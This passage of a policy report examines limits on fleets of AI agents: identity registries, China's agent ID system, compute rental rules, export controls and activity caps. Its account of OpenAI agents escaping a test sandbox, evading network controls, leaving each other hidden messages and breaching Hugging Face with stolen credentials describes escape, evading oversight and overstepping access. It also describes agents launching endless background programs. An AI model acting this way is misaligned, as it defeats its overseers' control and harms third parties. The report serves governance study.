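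The registry would help a victim find the firm, but it would not automatically let anyone limit the firm's total activity. Because each agent registers separately, 200 copies could have 200 identifiers, and a merchant that checked only whether each identifier existed could not tell that they belonged to the same firm. In identity systems, "pairwise" also usually means that a person has a different identifier for each organisation they deal with, so two merchants could not match their records either. The registry could count a principal's agents, but the proposal doesn't require this, and the registry might hold little information about their activity if counterparties rarely query it.

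The registry could also show a merchant that two identifiers belong to the same principal, or that a principal already has more than 20 agents running, without naming the principal. The merchant could then apply one limit to all of that principal's agents.

### China's national identity layer

China has built something similar as state infrastructure. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a July preprint by He, Shan and colleagues (2026), describes the system. Several of them work for organisations that run it. At the time, the system was being tested internally, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026.

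A person first proves their identity, including with a facial check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The service sends a reference number, but not the person's name, to the State Information Center, a separate public institution. The centre then links each of the person's agents to that number, which the ministry can match to the person. For companies, the system checks a national register of organisations instead.

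When a service demands accountability, the agent proves that it has a verified principal, and the service keeps a record of the call. To find the principal, a legal authority has to compel the centre to give up the agent's reference number and then compel the ministry to match it to a person, so neither institution learns the full link between the agent's call and its principal. If the centre revokes a credential, the agent can't use it for its next verified call, which is a clear advantage over Web Bot Auth.

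Both the Chinese system and the workshop's registry hide the principal's name from ordinary counterparties and reveal it through legal process. They differ in who holds the records and in what counterparties can compare. The Chinese system gives each agent a public address, like an email address, that stays the same everywhere. By comparing addresses, two services can tell they have dealt with the same agent, even though neither knows its owner.

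Copies are easy to add because a person goes through the identity check only once, and each new agent then needs only a short linking step. Helper agents that use their parent's connection to the system skip the linking step too, because they inherit the parent's credential and key. Investigators can then trace an action to the parent and its helpers as a group, but can't tell from the signature which of them acted. The firm could run its 200 copies as helpers of one registered agent.

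The State Information Center can readily see when one principal has many agents, because it links them all to one reference number. He et al. consider this linkage a privacy risk. A cap on a principal's total activity would need the same linkage, but the centre would also have to collect the call records that separate services hold.

No law requires an agent to have a verified principal in this system, and services can accept agents without one. The pressure to register therefore depends on how many services require it, as it would for the workshop's registry.

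### Designs in use and designs on paper

Large cloud companies already issue identities to the agents that run on their platforms. Bengio and colleagues cite Google Cloud, which ties each agent's credentials to the computing environment it runs in, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere, and Alibaba Cloud, which has its own identity service for agents. These identities mainly help customers control their own agents.

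| Design | What the identifier leads to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | The web address where the operator publishes its keys | In use; the Web Bot Auth standard is still a draft |
| Cloud platforms' credentials | One agent on the platform | In use |
| China's identity layer | A verified principal, through two institutions | Under internal testing in July 2026, with launch planned by the end of September |
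| Pseudonymous registry | A principal, through a third-party registry | Proposal |

Bengio and colleagues make traceable identity one of ten principles in their report on managing agents, a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. The principle calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and for credentials that have a defined scope, expire, and cannot be passed on by the agent. Like the registries, it helps people check whom they are dealing with, attribute actions afterwards, and intervene when an agent malfunctions. It is good guidance for a careful company, but because it relies on deployers to configure identity policies and manage credentials, it only weakly restrains a company that doesn't want to be identified.

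American standards are less advanced. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outlined a possible project on the subject in February. It drew more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST now plans a demonstration. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still asking for comments on the project's scope and feasibility. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

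Ordinary practice lags behind all these designs. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys, and the rest let them use credentials made for people. NIST notes, in a post that draws on the public comments, that identity systems have had many of the same problems for decades.

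### Missing, misleading and borrowed identifiers

An agent that passes as a human shows no identifier. Meunier and Major point out that a website can't pick out such an agent by its missing signature, because most web requests have none. To refuse unidentified agents, the site has to detect them by other means or make every visitor prove they are human. Chan and colleagues warn that better AI may defeat CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to check that visitors are human. Hadfield and colleagues are concerned about the burden on people of proving they aren't agents.

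A site can instead reward identification. Chan and colleagues suggest letting AI systems skip CAPTCHAs if they present an ID. A site might also allow an identified principal 1,000 searches an hour and an anonymous visitor ten. But if the firm's 200 copies pass as different people, they can make 2,000 searches an hour anonymously, twice what the firm would get by identifying itself. To make identification the better option, the site would have to cut the anonymous allowance below five, which would annoy its human visitors. People already expect to identify themselves for bank accounts and large purchases, so this approach suits those better than browsing.

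An agent can have a valid identifier that leads to a front person or shell company, which he and colleagues call a "straw principal". They expect a black market in verified identities to develop around their system, as it has around other real-name schemes, and concede that checking each person only once makes the problem worse. A legal trace would then work as designed but lead to someone who isn't really responsible or can't pay damages.

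The firm could use this route without buying anyone's identity. It could register ten copies under each of 20 subsidiaries, all of which are real legal persons, and a merchant that allowed ten agents per principal would admit all 200. To prevent this, the registry would have to record who ultimately owns each company and count the agents of commonly owned companies together.

New legal forms could make it harder to tell who is responsible for what an agent does. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill to create companies that people own but only agents operate, and that a similar proposal has been introduced in Delaware. They see a benefit in being able to sue and tax such companies, but warn that people might use them to shift liability onto an agent.

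A lent credential is harder to detect than a stolen one. Google Cloud's method stops a thief from using a credential outside the environment it belongs to, but it doesn't stop the rightful holder from running someone else's work there. Chan and colleagues suggest binding each ID cryptographically to its AI system's output to stop an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different system, but this doesn't help when the ID's owner cooperates.

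When someone lends a credential, the borrower's purchases use up the lender's allowance if the merchant counts by identifier, and investigators come to the lender first if the agent causes harm. An established company would probably refuse that risk for a stranger, but someone with few assets might accept it for a small fee, and most people have an allowance they don't use. If 200 such people each lend the firm a credential, every copy of the agent can have its own principal.

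### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case shows how investigators attribute an attack when the agents carry no useful identifier. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment. The agents escaped onto the internet and searched for solutions to their test tasks. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

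Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack, but it did not know which model had powered the agents. It reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know until the disclosure that its agents had entered another company's systems.

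OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the attack to OpenAI's models through ordinary forensic evidence. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI went public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

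A reliable identifier could have saved about a week by letting Hugging Face trace the agents on July 13 and ask OpenAI to stop them. Instead, the tests continued, and on July 19 agents were gaining further control of OpenAI's own systems.

An identifier scheme is much less likely to have prevented the breach. The agents had no reason to identify themselves, and they got in with other people's credentials. One agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. OpenAI (2026) states that the models also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. Anyone relying on those credentials to attribute the attack would have suspected innocent users. The agents also sent some of their traffic through other companies' services, which hid where it came from.

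Hugging Face could have required a separate agent identifier for automated access, but the agents also exploited flaws in its software, and anyone who breaks in that way can bypass such a check. OpenAI could have made its network sign everything leaving the test environment, but the agents escaped by getting around its network controls.

Better identification inside OpenAI might have helped more. Many of its research agents shared one credential for an internal software store. They left one another messages in the store and later escaped from it. If each agent had had its own credential, OpenAI could more easily have worked out which agents were doing what and cut them off individually. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work in early July, after the agents had taken over the store once.

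The agents' principal also wanted the truth to come out, or at least decided to disclose it. Hadfield and colleagues warn that future attacks may be harder to trace, because a malicious deployer would cover its tracks. Attribution has already exposed OpenAI to a lawsuit that California could not have brought against an unknown deployer. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued on November 16, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

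### The privacy objection

A system that can trace every agent can also reveal a great deal about the people who use them. An agent that books medical appointments, searches for a new job and donates to a political party leaves records that describe its principal's life. Hadfield and colleagues compare these records to the travel history linked to a passport and warn that centralised registries increase the privacy risk. Platforms have also repeatedly used people's identities to exploit them commercially, according to He and colleagues.

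Defenders of registries reply that counterparties need to know only that a responsible person exists. Both the workshop's registry and the Chinese system withhold the name, so a merchant has no name to sell or leak. This is a good answer to commercial surveillance, but companies can still build a profile of an agent if its identifier stays the same everywhere, and a delivery address alone may reveal whose agent it is.

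The greater risk comes from whoever can undo the pseudonym. Splitting the records between two institutions protects people from a breach or a corrupt employee at either one, but not from a government that controls both. He and colleagues acknowledge that the Chinese system has no technical control that would block an improper request, that nobody notifies the person who has been traced, and that no oversight body can combine the two institutions' logs to check a complete trace.

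A stronger design would encrypt the link so that several independent parties had to cooperate to reveal it. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, but note that the state would probably appoint those parties too. They advise against letting the state hold the means of tracing people unless courts can credibly restrain its use.

Privacy protection also disadvantages victims. In the Chinese system, someone defrauded by an agent can't look up its principal and has to persuade the authorities to open a trace. For a loss of $50, few people would bother and few police forces would help, so a deployer whose agents do a little harm to many people might never be traced.

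Requiring identification only for important transactions would be less intrusive. Chan and colleagues consider IDs most justified where AI systems could have a large effect, such as when they move money or contact real people. An agent could then read the news anonymously but would have to identify itself before sending 1,000 emails. The 200 copies would need identifiers for most of the actions that make them a concern.

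A cap on a principal's total activity requires someone to add up what all of its agents do, and privacy-preserving identifiers are designed to make that difficult. A registry could reduce the loss of privacy by storing only running totals and deleting the details, but it would still have to know which agents belong to the same principal.

National borders make adding up even harder. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong legal protections will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the agent economy will split between these two groups. A deployer could then register its agents in a country that rarely answers foreign requests. Counterparties elsewhere would have to decide whether to accept identifiers that they could verify but their own courts could not trace.

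## Limits on computing power when the deployer runs its own model

A model provider's quotas and identity checks apply only to its customers. The firm with 200 copies of its agent can avoid them by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own or rented machines. No model provider can then meter the firm's tokens or close its account, and the model's developer can't take the download back. The firm can also retrain the model to be less cautious. But it still needs chips, and each chip can produce only a limited number of tokens per second.

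The firm can also pay another company to run the model. Many companies host the same open-weight models, so one host's quota matters little if another has spare capacity. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. Even if each of the firm's copies read as much as the agent in Bottleneck Labs' 24-hour test, their combined 64 billion tokens a day would be about 0.16 per cent of that traffic.

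### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

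Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a gap of about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

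The firm therefore loses a few months of progress if a provider cuts it off. That hardly matters for writing web pages and sales letters. Cloutier and colleagues consider the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A six-month delay could matter more to an attacker, because defenders can use the better closed models during that time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

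The gap is wider for a deployer with little hardware. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a capability index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

### The hardware for 200 copies

Memory determines the smallest machine that can run a model. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from the AI chip rental company Spheron, gives the size of Kimi K3 as 1,561 gigabytes, and K3.1 Pro is just as large. The model consists mostly of 896 "experts". Each token uses only a few of them, but any token may need any expert, so all of them have to be in the chips' memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2,304 gigabytes and can hold the model, but one with eight of the slightly older B200 chips has 1,536, which is 25 gigabytes too little.

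Spheron measured K3.1 Pro on one eight-chip B300 server at 2,073 output tokens a second, with 64 requests running at once. The firm's 200 copies write 300,000 tokens a minute, or 5,000 a second, so they need

5,000 ÷ 2,073 ≈ 2.4 servers,

which in practice means three. On November 12, Spheron offered such a server for $53.92 an hour at its spot price, under which the machine can be taken back without notice. Three servers therefore cost about $162 an hour, or $116,000 for a 30-day month. The same amount of output from Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $259,000.

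A server's speed depends heavily on how many requests it handles together. To produce each new token, the chips read large parts of the model from memory, and simultaneous requests can share much of that reading. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites an industry test in which one type of Nvidia system produced 804 output tokens a second with five requests at once and 48,929 with 1,536.

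The hardware cost per agent is therefore lower in a large fleet. A single copy of the firm's agent needs a whole B300 server, at about $38,800 a month. The same server can keep up with about 83 copies, which lowers the monthly cost to $468 each, compared with $1,296 for a copy that uses Opus 5.5. The firm also pays for the server by the hour, not by the token, so it saves nothing by leaving its agents idle.

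Three servers may be too few, because agents read far more than they write. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in a set of coding and office tasks, agents typically sent the model about 30,000 tokens for the first response and about 200,000 by the 300th. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives a speed of 6,083 tokens a second per chip, including input, for coding by agents. If each of the 200 copies read as much as Bottleneck Labs' agent, together they would process about 747,000 tokens a second and need 123 chips, or 16 servers.

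The estimates below use Spheron's November spot prices:

| Basis of the estimate | Chips | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|
| Output only, at the speed Spheron measured | 24 B300 | $116,000 |
| Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64 chips | 64 B300 | $311,000 |
| Heavy reading, at the speed SemiAnalysis measured | 128 B300 | $621,000 |
| Output only, at the speed Lambda measured | 272 B200 | $1.02 million |

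The last row comes from a test by the cloud company Lambda, which got 298 output tokens a second from a pair of B200 servers running Kimi K3. Lambda ran 32 requests at once, each with a long input, so a busy fleet could probably get more output from each server. Rental prices also vary widely. At the $2.26 to $3.00 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis lists for August, the 24 chips in the first row would cost only $39,000 to $52,000 a month.

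Few individuals could pay $116,000 a month, but a firm with investors or steady sales could, since that is roughly the payroll of a small engineering team. A large company could pay it easily. An individual could still afford a short run. One server costs about $2,600 for a weekend and can run about 80 copies at once, which may be enough for someone who wants to send a flood of messages rather than run a business.

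Scarcity also limits what a deployer can rent. While Spheron was preparing its guide, the spot price of one older chip doubled in an afternoon, and guaranteed machines with several other types of chip were no longer offered. A shortage can delay a deployer, but nobody sets it as a safety limit, and it affects a hospital as much as a swarm of money-making agents.

### Customer checks at cloud companies

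A deployer who rents chips depends on a cloud company, which knows how many the deployer is using and can switch them off. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases. They argued that renting is easier to control than selling, because a cloud company can limit a customer's computing power precisely and suspend it at any time, while a government can't easily recall chips once they are sold.

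Egan and Heim were concerned with people who train frontier models. They proposed a threshold high enough to exempt everyone else, which the government would adjust over time. The firm with 24 chips is one of the customers that such a threshold is meant to exempt.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. Heim and colleagues argue that the companies can do much of this without reading customers' data, because they can use information they mostly already have to estimate how much computing a job has used and whether it is training or running a model.

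That would allow a cloud company to see that the firm is running a model around the clock on three servers, but it would show much less about why. A translation service, a hospital's records system and 200 agents selling web pages can all produce the same steady load. To tell them apart, the cloud company would have to inspect the text, which Heim and colleagues want to avoid, or ask the customer.

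In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would not have had to report foreign customers who only ran models, and neither requirement would have applied to American deployers. The rule was still not final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

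The largest cloud companies also set their own quotas on how many AI chips a new customer can rent in each region, and a customer who wants more has to ask. The quotas are on the number of machines, so they apply equally to training and to running agents. But they exist to share out scarce hardware and avoid unpaid bills, so a cloud company has little reason to refuse 24 chips to a firm that pays on time.

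### Reporting duties based on training

The executive order that Trump revoked had required developers to report to the government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners of computing clusters to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching the second threshold would have taken about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when the order appeared in 2023, at the precision then usual for training.

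Critics object that such thresholds miss fleets of agents altogether, and the running example bears them out. A model needs roughly two operations per token for each parameter that it uses. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, and the firm's copies write 12.96 billion tokens a month, so their output takes about

2 × 104 billion × 12.96 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹ operations a month.

At that rate, the firm would need about 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If its agents read as much as Bottleneck Labs' agent, and the servers processed every input token from scratch, the firm would still need about 20 years. The order would not have counted this work anyway, because the first threshold covered only training.

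Training thresholds identify the few companies that make the most capable models, so a government can ask those companies for safety tests before release. But once a company has published a model's parameters, a report on how it trained the model doesn't show who is running the model or how many copies are running.

### Export controls and remote-access rules

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. These controls apply to physical chips, which can train models or run agents. For years, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a third country, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export.

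The bureau changed its policy with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies these as companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

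"Significant" here means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is essentially the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. According to Nvidia's specifications, a B300 performs about 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 54,000. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s or 220 B300s.

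The firm's 24 chips come to about 1.3 million TPP, or 11 per cent of the threshold. Even the 128 chips in the heavy-reading estimate would stay well below it. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a data centre must add up the access all covered companies receive. Data centres that share work as a single system count together. A small Chinese deployer could therefore be refused service because other Chinese customers have used up the allowance.

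The rule covers running models as well as training them. It exempts systems that only rank or suggest products and content, but not systems that generate new content, so AI agents aren't exempt. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also applies when a company uses the chips to train or supply models for a covered company, so a covered deployer can't avoid the rule by having someone else host the model.

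To comply, chip suppliers have to look into their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the records they should keep of a foreign data centre's own checks, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls its clients. This resembles the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed but is narrower, because the supplier needs to know who owns a customer and has no duty to find out what the customer's AI agents do. A firm based in Ohio and owned by Americans could rent 24,000 chips without reaching any limit in this part of the rule.

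BIS can grant licences case by case, and data centres that already provide covered companies with significant computing power have 90 days to get one. It is uncertain whether all of the rule will last. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier supported a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one to regulate remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had still not passed it by November 17, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

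The same article describes Nvidia's own limit. The company has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Because the limit is a share of each customer's chips, a very large data centre could rent thousands of chips to Chinese deployers and remain an acceptable customer.

Some chips sold directly to China come with a similar duty. A January 2026 Federal Register notice makes these sales conditional on the recipient checking its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

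### Limits built into chips

When a deployer buys its own servers, no cloud company monitors how it uses them, so any limit has to apply when the chips are sold or work inside the chips.

The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, concerns where chips are. It would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a security mechanism that detects illegal diversion, and would require their makers to report credible signs of it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

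The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be as simple as periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that companies could move chips before a predictable inspection, and notes that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at short notice. The bill gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

A stricter option is for chips to answer signals from a server whose location is known. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives ten milliseconds after the server's request, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Someone can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

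Nvidia has developed software that estimates location from such delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Customers would choose whether to install it, so it would be a self-set limit unless a law required it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", while Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet them.

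The case for location checks rests on the present scale of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers. But a fleet of agents needs only a few dozen recent chips. A location check that reduced smuggling by 99 per cent could prevent someone from building a supercomputer and still leave enough chips for many fleets. It also would not stop anyone from running agents on chips that stay where they are permitted to be.

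Other designs would limit what a chip can do. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines two. One is a "fixed set", in which a chip can communicate at full speed only with a small group of others, so a buyer can't combine thousands of them into a supercomputer. This would limit training, but a deployer could still run many agents. Eight linked chips are enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro for about 83 copies of an agent, and copies on different servers don't need fast links between them.

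The other design, offline licensing, lets a chip work only with a valid licence for a limited amount of use. It could restrain agents because the limit counts use for running models as well as training them. But the licensing authority could shut down every business that depends on the chips, and so could a mistake or a break-in at the authority. The design would also affect only new chips, since nobody can add secure hardware to those already sold.

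### How large a fleet has to be to stand out

Defenders of compute limits reply to the objection about agent fleets that a large enough fleet needs a visible amount of hardware. The argument is sound for very large fleets. The following figures assume Spheron's measured speed and price, and count output only:

| Copies of the agent | B300 servers | Rent per month | Share of the 12 million TPP threshold |
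|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $38,800 | 4% |
| 200 | 3 | $116,000 | 11% |
| 2,000 | 25 | $971,000 | 90% |
| 20,000 | 242 | $9.4 million | 870% |

A customer that rents 242 servers stands out to its cloud company, which will know it by name and probably have staff assigned to its account. A fleet of 200 copies looks like any small AI business.

Better chips also raise the number of copies that can run undetected. In provisional results that NVIDIA published in November, 32 of its new Rubin chips, less than half of a 72-chip rack, produced 41,414 output tokens a second with Kimi K3. That is enough for about 1,650 copies of the firm's agent. The system drew about 101 kilowatts, so the share for 200 copies would be 12 kilowatts. That is about as much as ten American homes use on average, too little for electricity bills to reveal the copies.

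Operations per second, the basis of TPP, are also an imperfect measure of how many agents a chip can run. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, argues for taking memory and the links between chips into account as well. For example, the B200 server that is 25 gigabytes short of the memory needed to hold Kimi K3 can't run the model, even though it has plenty of processing power.

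Memory could therefore be a better basis for a rule about agents. The rule might require cloud companies to verify any customer, domestic or foreign, that rents for more than, say, a week enough linked memory to hold a leading open-weight model. The firm would have to identify itself when renting its first server. The rule would rarely affect hobbyists, because few of them spend $9,000 a week on computing. It would affect many universities and start-ups, but the check might require little more than the company details they already give for billing.

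A deployer could stay below that line with a smaller model. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small fits on a single B300 chip, which costs about $4,900 a month at Spheron's rate per chip. The weaker agent might fail at running a business but could still write convincing messages to strangers. A threshold low enough to cover that chip would also apply to much ordinary AI work.

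## Whether limiting the amount of activity limits an agent's ambition

Limits on tokens, dollars, accounts and chips restrict how much an agent can use, but they don't change its instructions. If the firm tells an agent to make as much profit as possible on $500 a month, the agent's goal is still unbounded. If the firm instead tells it to earn $2,000 and then stop, the goal is bounded no matter how large the budget is.

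An agent with budget *B* looks for the plan *a* that

maximises profit(*a*), subject to cost(*a*) ≤ *B*.

Lowering *B* removes the expensive plans without changing the order of the rest, and the expensive plans are not necessarily the harmful ones. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, writing all 50 false invoices cost perhaps $1, and one average payment would have brought in $247. Honest advertising rarely pays as well, so if its budget shrank, an agent that pursues only profit would give up advertising before false invoices.

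Making an agent more ambitious takes almost no effort. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview at first would not look for a better attack on AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, because it considered the task impossible. After a researcher sent a few short messages asking for something new and worth publishing, the model wrote a billion output tokens and found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack. The firm's 200 copies write that many tokens in two and a third days, so a token meter would show little difference between the two projects.

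### The argument for caps

A cap could still limit what an ambitious agent achieves. The argument runs as follows:

1. Large effects need many actions.
2. Actions cost resources.
3. An outside party can cap those resources.
4. An outside party can therefore cap the effects.

If limiting an agent's activity limits its ambition, nobody has to inspect its goal or trust its training. This works for some effects. A cap on messages also caps how many emails an agent can send, and running 5,000 online shops takes 5,000 shops' worth of hosting, stock and advertising. But each premise has exceptions, and an agent seeking the most profit per dollar is likely to find them.

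### A large effect for $100,000

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message is authentic. It was designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found a serious weakness in it after about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

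Several agents worked on the problem together. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but not whether an attacker could find that symmetry. One agent dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

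The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK's small 256 version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security. *Cryptography Engineering* (2026) points out that longer keys make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its whole purpose. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

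Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack harmed no users, and the standards process exists to find such flaws. The case still shows how much an agent can do with a modest budget. The firm's 200 copies spend $100,000 on output in less than 12 days. A customer with a $200,000 monthly cap could pay for two such projects a month. A low cap would have been an obstacle, since at $500 a month a customer would need almost 17 years to pay for one project.

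Sixty hours of work by several agents also involves a great many actions, so the HAWK attack does not refute the first premise as it stands. But the argument needs effects to grow roughly in proportion to actions, and the effects of discoveries don't grow that way. Finding the flaw cost $100,000, but anyone who has the resulting code can run it against a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours. Cryptography Engineering also notes that the attack extends well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics, which suggests that other schemes may have flaws that cost about as much to find.

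For searches like this one, a cap reduces the chance of success but not the size of the effect. Suppose that each $100 attempt to find some dangerous flaw has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding. A deployer with $500 a month can make five attempts, which gives a chance of about 0.5 per cent. If 1,000 deployers each try under the same cap, the chance that at least one succeeds that month is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

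The cap on each deployer is working as intended, and somebody still finds the flaw.

### Actions that cost almost nothing

An agent can stay active for a long time on very few tokens. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers drew agents into a conversation with each other that lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's price, those tokens would cost at most $1.20.

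The same agents readily started background programs with no end condition. Such a program is ordinary software and may never call a model again. An agent could write one that sends an email every minute, or 43,200 in a 30-day month, without adding to the agent's token count. The computer would still use electricity and the mail company could still count messages, so the second premise holds only in a weak form, because the actions use some resource but perhaps not the capped one.

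An agent can also do a lot of damage through a single mistake while spending very little. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026), a talk by an engineer at Anthropic, describes an agent that tried to delete computing jobs it had classed as unneeded. A fault removed the filter that should have selected those jobs, and the agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, which affected the work of roughly 20 engineers. One of the firm's copies writes less than five cents' worth of output in that time.

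### What an unchanged cap permits after two years

The third premise is that someone can cap the resources. Even a perfectly enforced cap on computing power might let agents do more each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this happens. They put 179 models on a single scale of ability and related each model's position to the computing used to train it:

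ability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* rises as training methods improve. They estimate *k* at 0.168 and the yearly rise in *b* at 0.297. The computing needed to reach a given ability therefore falls each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, an unchanged compute cap allows as much after one year as a cap six times as large allows today, and after two years as much as a cap 36 times as large.

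The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year, mainly because *k* comes from only three families of Llama models. The estimate is also for training, while a fleet of agents mostly uses computing to run a finished model. Better training methods reduce the computing needed to run a model when they allow a smaller one to do the same work. If developers took half of the sixfold gain (in logarithmic terms) as a smaller model and half as less training data, the model would shrink by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year, and the computing per token would fall with it.

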